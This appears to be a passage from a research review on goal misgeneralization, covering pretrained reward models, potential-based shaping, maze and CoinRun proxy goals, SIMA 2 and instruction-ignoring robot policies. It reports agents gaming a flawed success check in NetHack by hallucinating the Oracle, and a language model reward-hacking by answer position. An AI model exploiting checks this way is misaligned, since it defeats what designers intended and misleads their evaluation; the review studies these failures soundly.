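Φ(s) = 0.9 · σ(r(s)), or 0 if s ends the episode

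The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so capping the potential at 0.9 keeps the total reward for that step positive. Without such a limit, stepping onto a coin worth 3 at the end of the 64-tile level would give a reward of 3 − 6.3 = −3.3. The episode's total would still be correct, but the agent would be penalized for the most important step.

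Because a wrong potential cannot change which policies are best, the team could use two small, unreliable models, with 16 billion and 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on seven simulated robot tasks, such as pressing a button and turning a stove knob. The models' preferences were correct between 47.7 and 75.3 per cent of the time. Always choosing the first picture would have been correct 49.5 per cent of the time. In the four tabletop tasks, the larger model chose the second picture at least 80 per cent of the time, even though the team had shown it every pair in both orders.

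Müller and Kudenko compared agents trained on the success reward alone with agents that also received this bonus. The bonus sped up learning on all seven tasks, though only slightly on the two where the preferences were no better than guessing. On the button task, the bonus also beat a hand-written reward that used the exact positions of objects. When they instead added the network's output directly to the success reward, as an ordinary helper term, it helped about as much as the bonus on two tasks but interfered with learning on three others.

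In another test, on a door-opening task, they replaced the model with a simulated judge whose accuracy they could set, and trained 20 agents at each setting. Even when every preference was wrong, the agents started poorly but learned the task and ended up ahead of agents trained on the success reward alone. The researchers suggest that the misleading bonus may still have made the agents explore more.

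These results are good evidence that a helper term's form affects what an agent ends up doing, and that errors in a pretrained judge need not spoil the reward. The system keeps updating the potential and recalculating the rewards for stored experience, which raises a technical doubt about the guarantee. Bahrpeyma notes that the proof for changing potentials assumes each reward uses the potential that applied when the agent moved. The doubt seems minor here, since all the stored rewards come from one fixed potential between updates.

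The results give little evidence of what goal the agents learned. Müller and Kudenko scored each agent by its success reward on its training task. They moved the object at the start of every tabletop episode, which rules out an agent that repeats one movement, but they did not test the agents in situations that would distinguish one possible goal from another.

### Agents that get stuck on the helper reward

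A helper term can also come from written instructions for a task. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, tested this in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the agent must complete long sequences of moves before it earns any points. They took instructions from game forums and rewarded the agent when its behaviour matched them. The reward model combined a pretrained language encoder with an image encoder and a classifier, which they trained on 5,000 labelled clips.

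With a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, the agents escaped the rooms every time. Adding the language reward cut their success rate to 16.7 per cent. Huang and colleagues suspected that the model was rewarding behaviour that only partly matched an instruction. Given "cut down the tree", for example, an agent might receive some reward for getting just the action or just the object right. To check, they replaced the model with programmed rules that differed only in how strictly they matched behaviour to the instructions. The learning score in the table is higher when an agent wins earlier and more often.

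| Extra reward, added to the curiosity bonus | Learning score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Programmed rule, full matches only | 0.608 | 100% |
| Programmed rule, half reward for partial matches | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Programmed rule, partial matches in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| Language reward model | 0.069 | 16.7% |

When the rule let the agent follow the instructions in any order, a helper reward came to control its behaviour. The agent kept trying to follow the last instruction, to walk left to the door, even though the door was locked and it had not fetched the key.

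Huang and colleagues describe their bonus as potential-based, so their result seems to contradict the 1999 theorem. They explain that the best policy is still the best in theory, but that rewards for partial matches pull the agent off course and slow its learning. The guarantee may also not have applied, because their potential depends on the agent's actions as well as its situation. Bahrpeyma notes that advice of this kind is sound only if it changes how the agent selects actions and leaves the reward alone. Either way, a guarantee about the optimum doesn't help an agent that is still stuck when training ends.

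The finding comes from one game, and the team reports that language rewards sped up learning in its easiest room. Language also helped a weaker algorithm. Agents without the curiosity bonus never escaped any room, but they always escaped with the rule that required full matches. The instructions seem to help most when the agent cannot explore well on its own.

Hand-written helper terms can also leave agents with worse final behaviour. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated two-jointed arm to touch a target. One reward penalised distance from the target on every step and added 1 when the arm was inside it, while another gave −1 on every step until the arm came to rest on the target. Across 30 runs of each, the arms learned faster with the distance reward, but those trained with the −1 reward eventually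 reached the target in about a third of the time on the easy version of the task and about half the time on the hard one.

The distance reward more likely caused learning to get stuck at a mediocre policy than taught the first group to care about distance instead of the task. On the hard version, the arms trained on the plain charge also scored higher on the distance reward itself. If closeness had become the first group's goal, it pursued that goal poorly.

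### Finding a different way to earn the same reward

The closest experiment to this section's question is in *Motif* (2023), which trained an agent in NetHack, a dungeon game played on a text screen. Klissarov and colleagues asked the language model Llama 2 which of two game messages was better news for the player, trained a reward model on its answers, and added that model's output to the game's own reward. In one task, the agent earned a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon.

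Agents trained on the game's reward alone made no meaningful progress. With the added term, agents succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, though *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a later account, gives 40 per cent. But they almost never left the first level. They waited for a monster called a yellow mould, killed it and ate its corpse, which made them hallucinate. They then stood peacefully near another monster until it took on the appearance of the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as success.

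The fault was in the check, so this is outer misspecification. However, the helper term affected which fault the agent could exploit, because it had taught the agent to survive for thousands of turns, and an agent without that skill never found the trick. The team calls this "misalignment by composition" because agents trained on the language model's reward alone behaved sensibly.

When the researchers reworded their Llama 2 prompt but kept its meaning almost the same, the new agents went down into the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. The success reward was still 50 for either solution, but a small change in the helper term changed which one the agents learned. This shows that a pretrained reward can influence what an agent learns to do even when the task reward does not distinguish between the outcomes, although the influence here was unintended and hard to predict.

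### Tracing behaviour to one term

No published experiment seems to have traced an agent's behavior in new situations to a single term in reward code written by a language model. Researchers have mostly varied the process that produces the code. *RF-Agent* (2026), for instance, reports how performance on three robot tasks changes when the system searches for rewards differently or reasons less about them, but not how it changes when a term is removed from the reward.

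*Identify, Classify, Act* (2026), a study of language models, comes closer to answering this question. Researchers trained a small model to decide which instructions in outside data it should follow, then repeated the training with one of the reward's four terms missing. Without the term for rejecting harmful instructions, the model complied too readily, and without the term for following harmless ones, it refused too much. Without the term for the structure of its answers, it still rejected nearly all harmful instructions but was much less useful. Each term had a distinct effect, but people had designed the terms. The experiment also shows only what the model failed to learn without a term, not whether any term had become its goal.

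The same method would work on generated reward code. Suppose a language model writes a reward for a humanoid robot that has to walk to a target, and includes a term for standing upright. The designer could train some robots with that term and others without it, make sure that all of them can crouch, and then put a low beam between the robot and the target. If only the robots trained with the term stop at the beam, the term caused them to stop.

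The designer could then run the reward code on both outcomes, as in the 64-tile level. If staying upright in front of the beam earns more than crouching under it, the reward is wrong. If crouching earns more, the robot has misgeneralized its goal. This calculation is exact with reward code, but a vision-language model would have to judge a scene that may be as unfamiliar to it as to the robot.

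## What happened when a language model's feedback was used against goal misgeneralization?

In the earlier experiments, researchers used pretrained rewards to teach a task, and any effect on the agent's goal was incidental. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a pretrained model's feedback to correct an agent that had already learned the wrong goal. They trained the agent with a correct reward in mazes that encouraged a proxy goal, then replaced that reward with one based on GPT-4's preferences. In most settings they tried, the agent then did better in unfamiliar mazes. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from GPT-4.

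### Pausing a maze agent

The task comes from Langosco and colleagues. A mouse gets a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese and nothing otherwise. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse still went to that corner after the researchers moved the cheese. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese placed anywhere, but agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

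Nait El Barj and Sautory compared two agents at each region size from 1 to 10. The first trained on the game's own reward for all 75 million steps. The second trained on it for two thirds of those steps, and then the researchers paused its training.

The researchers recorded 300 rollouts, or records of the agent's moves through training mazes, and gave samples to GPT-4 Turbo as text. Each maze was a grid of numbers, with 1 for a wall, 0 for an open path, 2 for the mouse's starting point and 10 for the cheese. In the prompt, they explained that the mouse succeeded in training and asked in what other settings it might fail. In 80 per cent of queries, the answer included the problem that the training mazes did not distinguish the cheese from its location. One answer listed eight possible problems, including moving walls, larger mazes and decoy cheeses. The researchers pursued only the one about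 the cheese's location.

Next they ran the paused agent in new mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, without updating its policy, and recorded 158 rollouts. The mouse reached the cheese within 50 steps in 46 per cent of them, so they cut every rollout to at most 50 steps. They formed 1,800 pairs of rollouts from mazes of equal size and asked GPT-4 which rollout in each pair it preferred, telling it that the mouse should get to the cheese and generalize that goal. They asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers, because GPT-4 slightly favoured whichever rollout came second.

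They then fitted a reward model, r, to these preferences. The loss is like the one Wang and colleagues used for pairs of frames, except that each rollout's score is the sum of the rewards r gives to its transitions.

Finally, they resumed training in the original mazes, with the cheese near the corner, for the remaining 25 million steps. The reward was now

R′ = λ · r + (1 − λ) · R

where R is the game's reward. In the main version λ was 1, so the agent no longer received the game's reward at all. The policy itself never trained in a maze with the cheese far from the corner.

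### What improved

The agents that finished their training on the new reward kept the highest possible score in the training mazes. In mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, they scored higher than the ordinary agents at region sizes 2 to 7 and 9, with the largest difference at size 4. At sizes 1, 8 and 10, the two groups scored about the same.

At size 1 the cheese is always in the corner, so no training maze separates the goal from that location. The theorem on ambiguous training environments explains why a better judge would not help. At the largest sizes, the ordinary agents were already learning a more general goal, which left less to correct. When the researchers set λ to 0.5, giving the game's reward equal weight, the improvement disappeared at sizes below 4. They think the game's reward outweighed the reward model's rare and mild penalties for biased behaviour.

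The paper describes one agent per method at each size and mentions no repeated runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance. A gain at size 9 but not at 8 or 10 looks like noise. But seven gains and no losses would be unlikely if the method had no effect. The paper's table of settings also gives a total of 50 million steps instead of 75 million. If the ordinary agents stopped at 50 million, they had a third less training than the others, which would make the comparison unfair.

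The most important qualification is that, according to the researchers, the agent always learned a location rather than a feature of the goal, whichever way they trained it. They suggest that location may be easier to learn, or that the cheese may not stand out enough. If they are right, the new reward gave the mouse a less harmful location habit but did not teach it to seek cheese. A mouse that wandered more widely before settling near the corner would also find more cheese, even if it was not seeking it. A version of the invisible-coin test that Langosco and colleagues used in CoinRun could help settle this by measuring how often the same mouse would run into cheese it could not see.

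### How good the judge was

To measure GPT-4's reliability, Nait El Barj and Sautory showed it 100 mazes with a path drawn through each and asked whether the path reached the cheese. Half of the paths did, and GPT-4 answered correctly for 77 per cent of the mazes. When they asked it to solve 50 mazes itself, it solved 10 per cent, and all the mazes it solved needed three moves or fewer. They conclude that a model can supervise a task it cannot do, which would matter for using such models to oversee more capable agents.

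However, the comparison overstates the gap, because guessing would be right half the time on the first question and almost never on the second. A judge that misjudges 23 per cent of paths is also a poor substitute for a programmed rule, which could check without error whether a path ends at the cheese.

The reward model was cautious about preferring one rollout over another. When GPT-4 had preferred one of two rollouts, the reward model preferred the same one in only 52 to 53 per cent of cases (its recall), and it seems to have treated most of the others as ties. When the reward model did prefer one, GPT-4 had preferred the same one in 95 to 97 per cent of cases (its precision). Only 39 per cent of the pairs that the reward model treated as ties were ties for GPT-4. The researchers consider this caution useful because it filters out noise in GPT-4's labels. These figures measure agreement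 with GPT-4, which could itself be wrong. They may also be slightly too high, since a validation pair needed only one rollout from a maze that was new to the reward model.

High precision does not show that the model had learned to reward reaching the cheese, because reaching it ends the episode and so makes successful rollouts shorter. Suppose a model gave −0.1 for every transition. A successful 12-step rollout would total −1.2 and a failed 50-step one −5.0, so the model would give the successful one a 98 per cent chance of being preferred. It would match many of GPT-4's choices even though its rewards did not depend on the cheese.

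*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error reward confusion. The fitted reward depends on something that merely accompanies success. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that irrelevant features, noisy preferences and partly hidden situations all made such errors worse. Agents that optimized the resulting rewards moved into situations the reward model had not been trained on, where they earned a high learned reward and a low true one. That did not happen in the training mazes here, since the agents' true score stayed at its maximum.

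### Where the improvement came from

If the reward model had learned the game's rule perfectly, it would have given the same rewards as the game in the original mazes. By the swapping argument, the last 25 million steps would then have had the same effect as ordinary training, so the improvement must come from differences between the learned reward and the exact one. A more accurate reward would have helped less here, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the second claim about pretrained rewards.

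The researchers think the reward model had learned to penalize the mouse for going to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. It could only have learned this from the new mazes, because the cheese was never far from the corner in the old ones. The penalty could still affect the policy in the old mazes when the region was larger than one location, since the mouse would sometimes be in the corner with the cheese a few squares away. This fits the finding that there was no gain at size 1. But the game's reward already discouraged stopping in an empty corner, since it gave nothing there, so the penalty would mostly have made the same discouragement stronger or more immediate.

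GPT-4 was probably not essential to either of its tasks. Langosco and colleagues had already published the problem it diagnosed, and Nait El Barj and Sautory chose that problem from its list. A simple program could have labelled the rollouts more accurately. Nait El Barj and Sautory justify using GPT-4 by supposing that the designer cannot obtain a reward for the new mazes or cannot alter the training environment. A pretrained judge would be valuable in the first case, but the second is harder to reconcile with their method, which needs to run the agent in altered mazes.

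More frequent scoring could also explain the improvement, since the game gives no reward until the mouse reaches the cheese, while the reward model scores every step. Müller and Kudenko's door-opening agents learned faster with a bonus based on preferences that were always wrong, so even a reward model with wrong preferences might have made the mouse explore more. The researchers did not report the runs that would distinguish between these explanations.

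| What happens after the pause | What a similar improvement would suggest |
|---|---|
| Train in mazes with the cheese anywhere, using the game's reward | The new mazes are enough, if the designer can train in them |
| Train in the original mazes, with a reward model fitted to a program's labels for the same rollouts | GPT-4's judgment was unnecessary |
| Train in the original mazes, with a reward model fitted to GPT-4's preferences between rollouts from the original mazes | The new mazes were unnecessary |
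| Train in the original mazes, with a reward model fitted to randomly shuffled preferences | A change of reward helps, whatever its content |
| Do no more training | Ordinary training had made the agent worse after the pause |

The first of these runs is the most important because its result would show how much of the available improvement Nait El Barj and Sautory's method achieved. They call this run the straightforward solution, but set it aside because of their assumption about the designer. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels, with the ordinary reward, greatly reduced goal misgeneralization.

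Resuming training in the original mazes may also have limited the new reward's effect. Brown and Young found that when the objects in their two training stages shared a feature, such as colour, the second stage strengthened the agents' preference for that feature. The agents also valued the second object's other feature much less than they would have without the overlap. In the maze experiment, both stages rewarded going towards the upper right. If the same effect occurs there, more training in those mazes would reinforce the agent's habit of going to that location and give it little reason to learn about cheese.

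### The ACE agent

An earlier attempt on CoinRun gave the agent new levels but no new reward. It is based on concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines this as safely extending a concept, feature or goal from a narrow training context to a more general one. They argue that most human concepts refer to collections of features that usually occur together, and that a concept breaks down when those features separate. For example, people once defined death as the heart stopping, but a police AI using this definition today would arrest heart transplant surgeons. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" separate in the same way when the coin moves.

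Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested an algorithm called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) in *CoinRun*. They first trained an agent as Langosco and colleagues had, with the coin always on the right. The agent then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without reward, moving mostly to the right and saving images from the first 50 steps of each level. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

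A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two candidate rewards. For the main agent, a person looked at an image representing each candidate and chose the coin, a choice the researchers describe as a single bit of information. The main agent then trained on the chosen reward for 100,000 steps in levels with randomly placed coins. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 other levels and compared them with a simple policy that always moved or jumped to the right.

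| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over always going right |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard training | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE with a person's choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

In one level, the standard agent left the coin behind and jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent turned back for the coin. This is better evidence of a changed goal than a higher average score alone. But the ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The team did not report the score of an agent trained with the true reward on randomly placed coins, so it is hard to tell how much of this shortfall is due to the agent's goal and how much to dying on the way.

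ACE is proprietary, which makes the result difficult to check. Kahn (2023) reported in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough* that Aligned AI, which developed ACE, had a patent pending. Armstrong and colleagues disclose only that ACE uses unlabelled data and diversification, a technique that trains several models to fit the same labelled examples while disagreeing on unlabelled ones.

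A published method of this kind, D-BAT, shows how that can work. Suppose two models each estimate the probability that a frame deserves a reward, p₁ and p₂. Besides fitting the labelled frames, the models try to reduce this loss on the unlabelled ones:

−log [p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

The expression in brackets is the probability that the two models disagree. If both give 0.9 to a frame in which the hero touches a coin in the middle of a level, the loss is 1.71. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the loss is 0.20. On the training levels both must reward the same frames, so they can reduce the loss only by relying on different features.

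Such methods depend heavily on the unlabelled data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested D-BAT and a related method, DivDis, on image classification. D-BAT worked best when the misleading feature always contradicted the true one in the unlabelled images, and DivDis when it did so half the time. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the data departed from their best mixtures. If the two features always occurred together, the methods could not separate them. The study did not test ACE, but CoinRun's random coin positions gave ACE an unusually convenient set of new levels, which a designer might not have elsewhere.

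Unlabelled levels can show that two goals differ, but not which one the designer meant. Kahn's article describes ACE as testing which candidate better accounts for the new data, but in the published experiment a person made that choice. The prudent agent, which had no such help, did worse. Armstrong and colleagues expect later versions to make the choice automatically. A vision-language model given the instruction "get the coin" might be able to choose between the two images, which would be a small contribution to the learned goal. No published experiment appears to have tried this.

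The maze agent and the ACE agent also finished training in different environments. The ACE agent practised in levels where going right and getting the coin had different results, while the maze agent went back to its original mazes. This may matter because of a finding in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). Letting CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help consistently improved performance, but when the decision to ask relied on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. Such an agent needs to learn to detect the coin before it can pursue it, and levels with the coin always at the end give it little reason to.

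### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the maze experiment, but later projects have developed parts of it. *EnvGen* (2024) uses a language model to design training environments around an agent's weaknesses in Crafter, a survival game. When the agent was poor at collecting coal, for example, the model generated an environment focused on coal. An agent that spent about half of its 1.96 million steps in generated environments learned to collect coal and make a stone pickaxe significantly faster than one trained only in the original game. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), the agent is a language model that receives summaries of its failures and proposes the next training environment. Both projects then train the agent in the new environments, a step that Nait El Barj and Sautory left out. But both aim to improve skills, and a missing skill is easier to notice than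 a proxy goal that earns full reward.

*Masked IRL* (2025) instead uses a language model to resolve ambiguity in the reward. A robot learns a reward function from human demonstrations, but many reward functions could explain the same demonstrations, so the language model uses the person's instruction to identify which parts of the situation matter. The ambiguity is like the one between the corner and the cheese, but it is in the reward function. Even if the method infers the correct reward, a robot could still learn a proxy for it.

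Language models can also develop goal misgeneralization, the problem they were meant to diagnose. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), researchers trained a language model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was option A. Every reward was correct, but the model learned to choose by position, much as the mouse learned to go to the corner.

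The closest later work on mazes is the regret-based training of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, which needs a reliable reward in the unusual mazes. Nait El Barj and Sautory assume that no such reward is available. No one has tested combining the two approaches by training an agent in the unusual mazes on rewards from a pretrained judge, then comparing it with an agent trained in the same mazes on the game's own reward.

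## Does training on many goals stated in language remove proxy goals?

The maze mouse and the CoinRun agents had a single goal throughout training, so they could earn full reward without any information about what the designer wanted. An agent that receives a new instruction in each episode may need to follow the instruction to earn full reward. This kind of training used to take a lot of work, because somebody had to write a success check for every instruction. Language models can now write the checks. *LARG, Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation* (2023) used one to produce goals and reward functions for a robot arm from 32 written task descriptions. A vision-language model of the kind Baumli and colleagues used can score how well a picture matches almost any sentence.

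The ease of scoring might therefore influence the learned goal more than its accuracy does. The swapping argument leaves open this second route, in which the pretrained reward lets the designer train in situations that nobody could score before.

*Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, Starace's 2023 master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, proposed language as a remedy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe it as an attempt to push the agent's inductive bias towards the right goal by giving it tasks in natural language. Starace reasons that a reward is a single number that can stand for several goals, while a sentence can specify which goal is meant, as "go to the line" would in the maze with the yellow line. The thesis's code, listed on the software index Ecosyste.ms, adapts code from BabyAI, a simple grid world for agents that follow instructions, and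 one of its demonstration videos shows the instruction "go to the key".

An instruction like "go to the line" identifies the goal for a reader who knows the words, but a policy has to learn from training how the words relate to reward. If every training instruction is "go to the line", a policy that ignores it loses no reward. A policy built on a pretrained language model might start with some knowledge of what "line" means, but the reward does nothing to preserve it. The policy has to use the instruction only if the instruction changes while the scene stays the same.

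### Four objects in one room

Suppose a room contains a ball, a cube, a key and a box. In each episode, a program picks one at random and tells the agent to go to it. The episode ends when the agent touches any object, with a reward of 1 if it was the right one. An agent that always goes to the ball succeeds 25 per cent of the time, and so does one that picks at random. An agent that follows the instruction succeeds every time. The gap in average reward is 0.75, compared with 0.02 in the thousand-maze example and 0 in CoinRun levels where the coin is always at the end.

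A gap this large can remain even when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict at random in 10 per cent of episodes. The agent that follows instructions then averages 0.90, and the agent that ignores them averages 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, so the gap is still 0.60. In this example, a noisy judge with four instructions separates the two agents' rewards better than a perfect judge with one.

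But the agent must not be able to try every object. Suppose the episode continues until the agent touches the right object, the objects are 10 steps apart, and the reward shrinks by 1 per cent with each step. An agent that visits all four objects in a fixed order averages 0.78, while one that goes straight to the target gets 0.90, so the gap falls to 0.12.

The pairing of instructions with scenes matters even more. If a policy ignores the instruction, the best it can do is recognise the scene s and pursue whichever goal is most common there. If achieving one goal rules out achieving the others, its success rate is at most

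Σ P(s) · max P(l | s), summed over scenes s

where P(s) is the share of episodes in scene s, and the maximum is over the instructions l that occur there. For the single room, this gives 0.25. Now suppose there are four rooms with different wallpaper, and the designer always asks for the ball in the first, the cube in the second, the key in the third and the box in the fourth. The agent still gets four instructions equally often, but the formula gives 1.00, because the wallpaper identifies the task. A thousand rooms with one instruction each would be no better.

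### Red balls

Varying the instruction does not guarantee that the agent learns what each word refers to. Suppose every ball in training is red and nothing else is. When the instruction is "go to the ball", an agent that goes to the ball and an agent that goes to the red thing act the same way and earn the same reward. Training on thousands of other instructions about keys and boxes does not change this. The two agents can behave differently when the room also contains something red that isn't a ball and the instruction still asks for the ball.

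| Room, with the instruction "go to the ball" | Agent that goes to the ball | Agent that goes to something red |
|---|---|---|
| Red ball, blue cube, green key, yellow box | 100% | 100% |
| Red ball, red cube, green key, yellow box | 100% | 50% |
| Blue ball, red cube, green key, yellow box | 100% | 0% |

Putting a red cube in episodes that ask for the cube does not help remove the proxy goal, because an agent can associate "cube" with the right shape and still associate "ball" with red.

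Adding more goals can even reduce the reward lost to this mistake. Suppose a quarter of the instructions ask for the ball, and 4 per cent of the rooms contain a red cube beside the red ball, as in the second row. An agent that misunderstands "ball" loses an average of 0.25 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.005 reward per episode. If the designer increases the number of targets from four to 1,000 and asks for each equally often, the loss falls to 0.00002, and training is less likely to correct the mistake.

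Shared words might offset this. Instructions such as "go to the green key" and "go to the yellow key" teach the agent to treat colour and shape separately for keys, and a network might extend that to balls. Whether it does depends on its inductive bias, which is hard to predict. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the maze with the yellow line and the red line, and tested them over more than 10 million episodes. They attributed the apparent preference for colour to agents detecting the goal object through a specific colour channel of the image. Brown and Young's agents tended to rely more on shape, so a designer can't assume that a new agent will have either tendency.

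*Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn, 2023) studies a simple environment in which an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often for no apparent reason. Dorn tentatively suggests that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues, much as an instruction would.

### SIMA 2 and tasks written by a model

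Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 follows instructions in many three-dimensional video games, using only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. The team first trained a version of the Gemini model on recordings of people playing, paired with instructions (*SIMA 2*, 2025). They then used reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could verify. Google's contractors supplied most of these tasks by exploring from random points in the games and suggesting several things to do from each. This pairs one starting point with several instructions, as the four-object example requires. Because the rewards in this stage came from programmed checks, any benefit came from the variety of tasks and not from a pretrained reward.

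The team tested SIMA 2 in two games it had not trained on, the Viking survival game ASKA and a set of Minecraft tasks. It beat its predecessor by more than 10 per cent in each. In Minecraft it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for its predecessor. People who had never played either game succeeded on about 19 per cent of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32 per cent of a sample of the ASKA tasks, but the team warns against comparing these results directly with the agents' because people and agents failed in different ways.

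An agent that ignored its instructions would do badly on tests like these, where a player could do many different things from the same point. In some tasks, the team also limited how much the agent could do after it had succeeded, so it could not score by trying things until one worked. These results are good evidence that SIMA 2 does not simply repeat a favourite task. They are weaker evidence on whether it learned proxies like "red thing". In ASKA, SIMA 2 found a campfire that looked different from those in its training games, which suggests that it had learned more than what a campfire looks like in one game, but an agent looking for any source of firelight would have found it too.

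The team used pretrained rewards at a later stage, when it let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposed tasks, and another watched videos of the attempts and scored them from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. On a fixed set of tasks, SIMA 2 went from succeeding on fewer than a quarter to succeeding on all of them. But the same Gemini reward model produced both the training scores and these results, so any error it made consistently would have raised both. A separate test, in which the team gave the agent instructions by hand, is better evidence. The agent got much further through the game than before and built a shelter within an hour.

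The team also had SIMA 2 practise in city scenes produced by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds, and then tested it in natural landscapes. Its scores improved on most of the new tasks. The scenery changed a great deal between training and testing, but the relationship between instruction and target may not have. One training task was to find a lollipop in a candy store, and one test task was to find a red mushroom. An agent that had learned to go to the brightest small object might do well at both. To detect this, the team would have needed to put a bright object next to a dull one and ask for the dull one.

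### Robots that carry on with the old task

Robot researchers have run tests closer to this. A vision-language-action model is a robot policy, built on a vision-language model, that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Researchers usually train these policies to imitate recorded human demonstrations, with no reward.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three such policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, first with the usual instructions and then with none.

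| Policy | All tasks, with instructions | All tasks, without instructions | Tasks that share one scene, without instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π₀ | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |
| π₀.₅ | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |

The last column covers the LIBERO-Goal suite, where ten tasks share a single scene. A policy that always performed the same task would succeed 10 per cent of the time, and two of the three policies succeeded at almost exactly that rate. In the other suites, a policy can often infer the task from the scene. In one of them, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 98.4 per cent of the time with instructions and 98.2 per cent without them. These results follow the same pattern as the single room and the four wallpapered rooms.

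Removing the instruction at test time gives a policy an unfamiliar input, which could itself disrupt its behaviour. *LangForce* (2026) avoids this problem by training a policy without any instructions. That policy succeeded on 44.6 per cent of attempts across 24 simulated household tasks, while the same kind of policy trained with instructions succeeded on only 47.8 per cent. *LangForce* attributes this to training and test scenes so similar that the policy could map images almost directly to actions.

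The policies score well on the original instructions, so the problem appears only when the instruction changes. Fang and colleagues next gave the policies new, feasible instructions in the same scenes. π₀.₅ completed the new task in 13.2 per cent of attempts and the old one in 60.9 per cent. For π₀ the figures were 9.6 and 45.0 per cent, and for OpenVLA-OFT they were 0.4 and 78.6 per cent. In a similar test in *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), policies still did the original task in nearly every attempt. One was told to pick up the butter but picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training.

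These failures might only show that the robots could not do the new tasks. To test this, Fang and colleagues removed the object used in each scene's training task and repeated the new instructions. Average success rose from 20 to 40 per cent, and π₀.₅'s success rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. So in many of the earlier failures, the robot probably could do the new task but acted on the familiar object instead. By Shah and colleagues' definition, these cases look like goal misgeneralization. The remaining failures could be due to a lack of skill.

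The proxy is sometimes cruder than a preference for one object. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) replaced an instruction about salad dressing with strings such as "xxx", and the robot made almost the same movements. With the target object removed from the scene, the robot carried on and grasped at the air. It seems more likely to have learned a place to reach for, as the mouse learned the corner, than to have learned to look for the salad dressing.

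Other tests have found policies that do respond to language. *InstructMove* (2026) kept 100 scenes fixed and changed only the instruction, and π₀.₅ could use a valid description to find a newly named object. But if one object stood out or was the only feasible choice, the policy might behave the same way when the instruction was empty or named an absent object. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff (2026) applied activation patching to π₀.₅ and another policy, GR00T N1.7. This method copies internal activity from a run on one instruction into a run on another and measures how much the action changes. Both policies reacted strongly to empty instructions and directional words, but much less to rewording or the names of absent objects. Ignoring a rewording is desirable, but a robot that ignores the name of an absent object may go ahead with something else.

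Even a policy's response to directional words may depend on the images it sees. In *LA4VLA* (2026), a policy moved in clearly different directions when given opposite instructions with the images that normally accompanied them. After researchers replaced the images, its movements no longer reliably differed between the instructions.

Fang and colleagues found that they could strengthen the influence of the instruction without further demonstrations of the new tasks. They compare the action the policy would take with the instruction to the action it would take from the image alone, and exaggerate the difference:

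a = a_image + ω · (a_both − a_image)

Suppose the image alone would move the gripper 2 cm to the left, and adding the instruction reduces this to 1 cm. If ω is 3, the method triples that 1 cm change, so the gripper moves 1 cm to the right. The best version of this method raised π₀.₅'s success on new instructions from 13.2 to 21.7 per cent, but the policy still did the old task in 36.2 per cent of attempts. The method can only amplify a response to language that the policy already has.

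### How much imitation explains

These robot policies learned from demonstrations, so their failures are not direct evidence about agents trained with pretrained rewards. But the four-object arithmetic also applies to imitation. If the demonstrations in one room go to four different objects, no single movement can match them all, and training will favour a policy that uses the instruction. Fang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to datasets that demonstrate only a few of the tasks possible in each scene. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness if the designer rewards only one task per scene.

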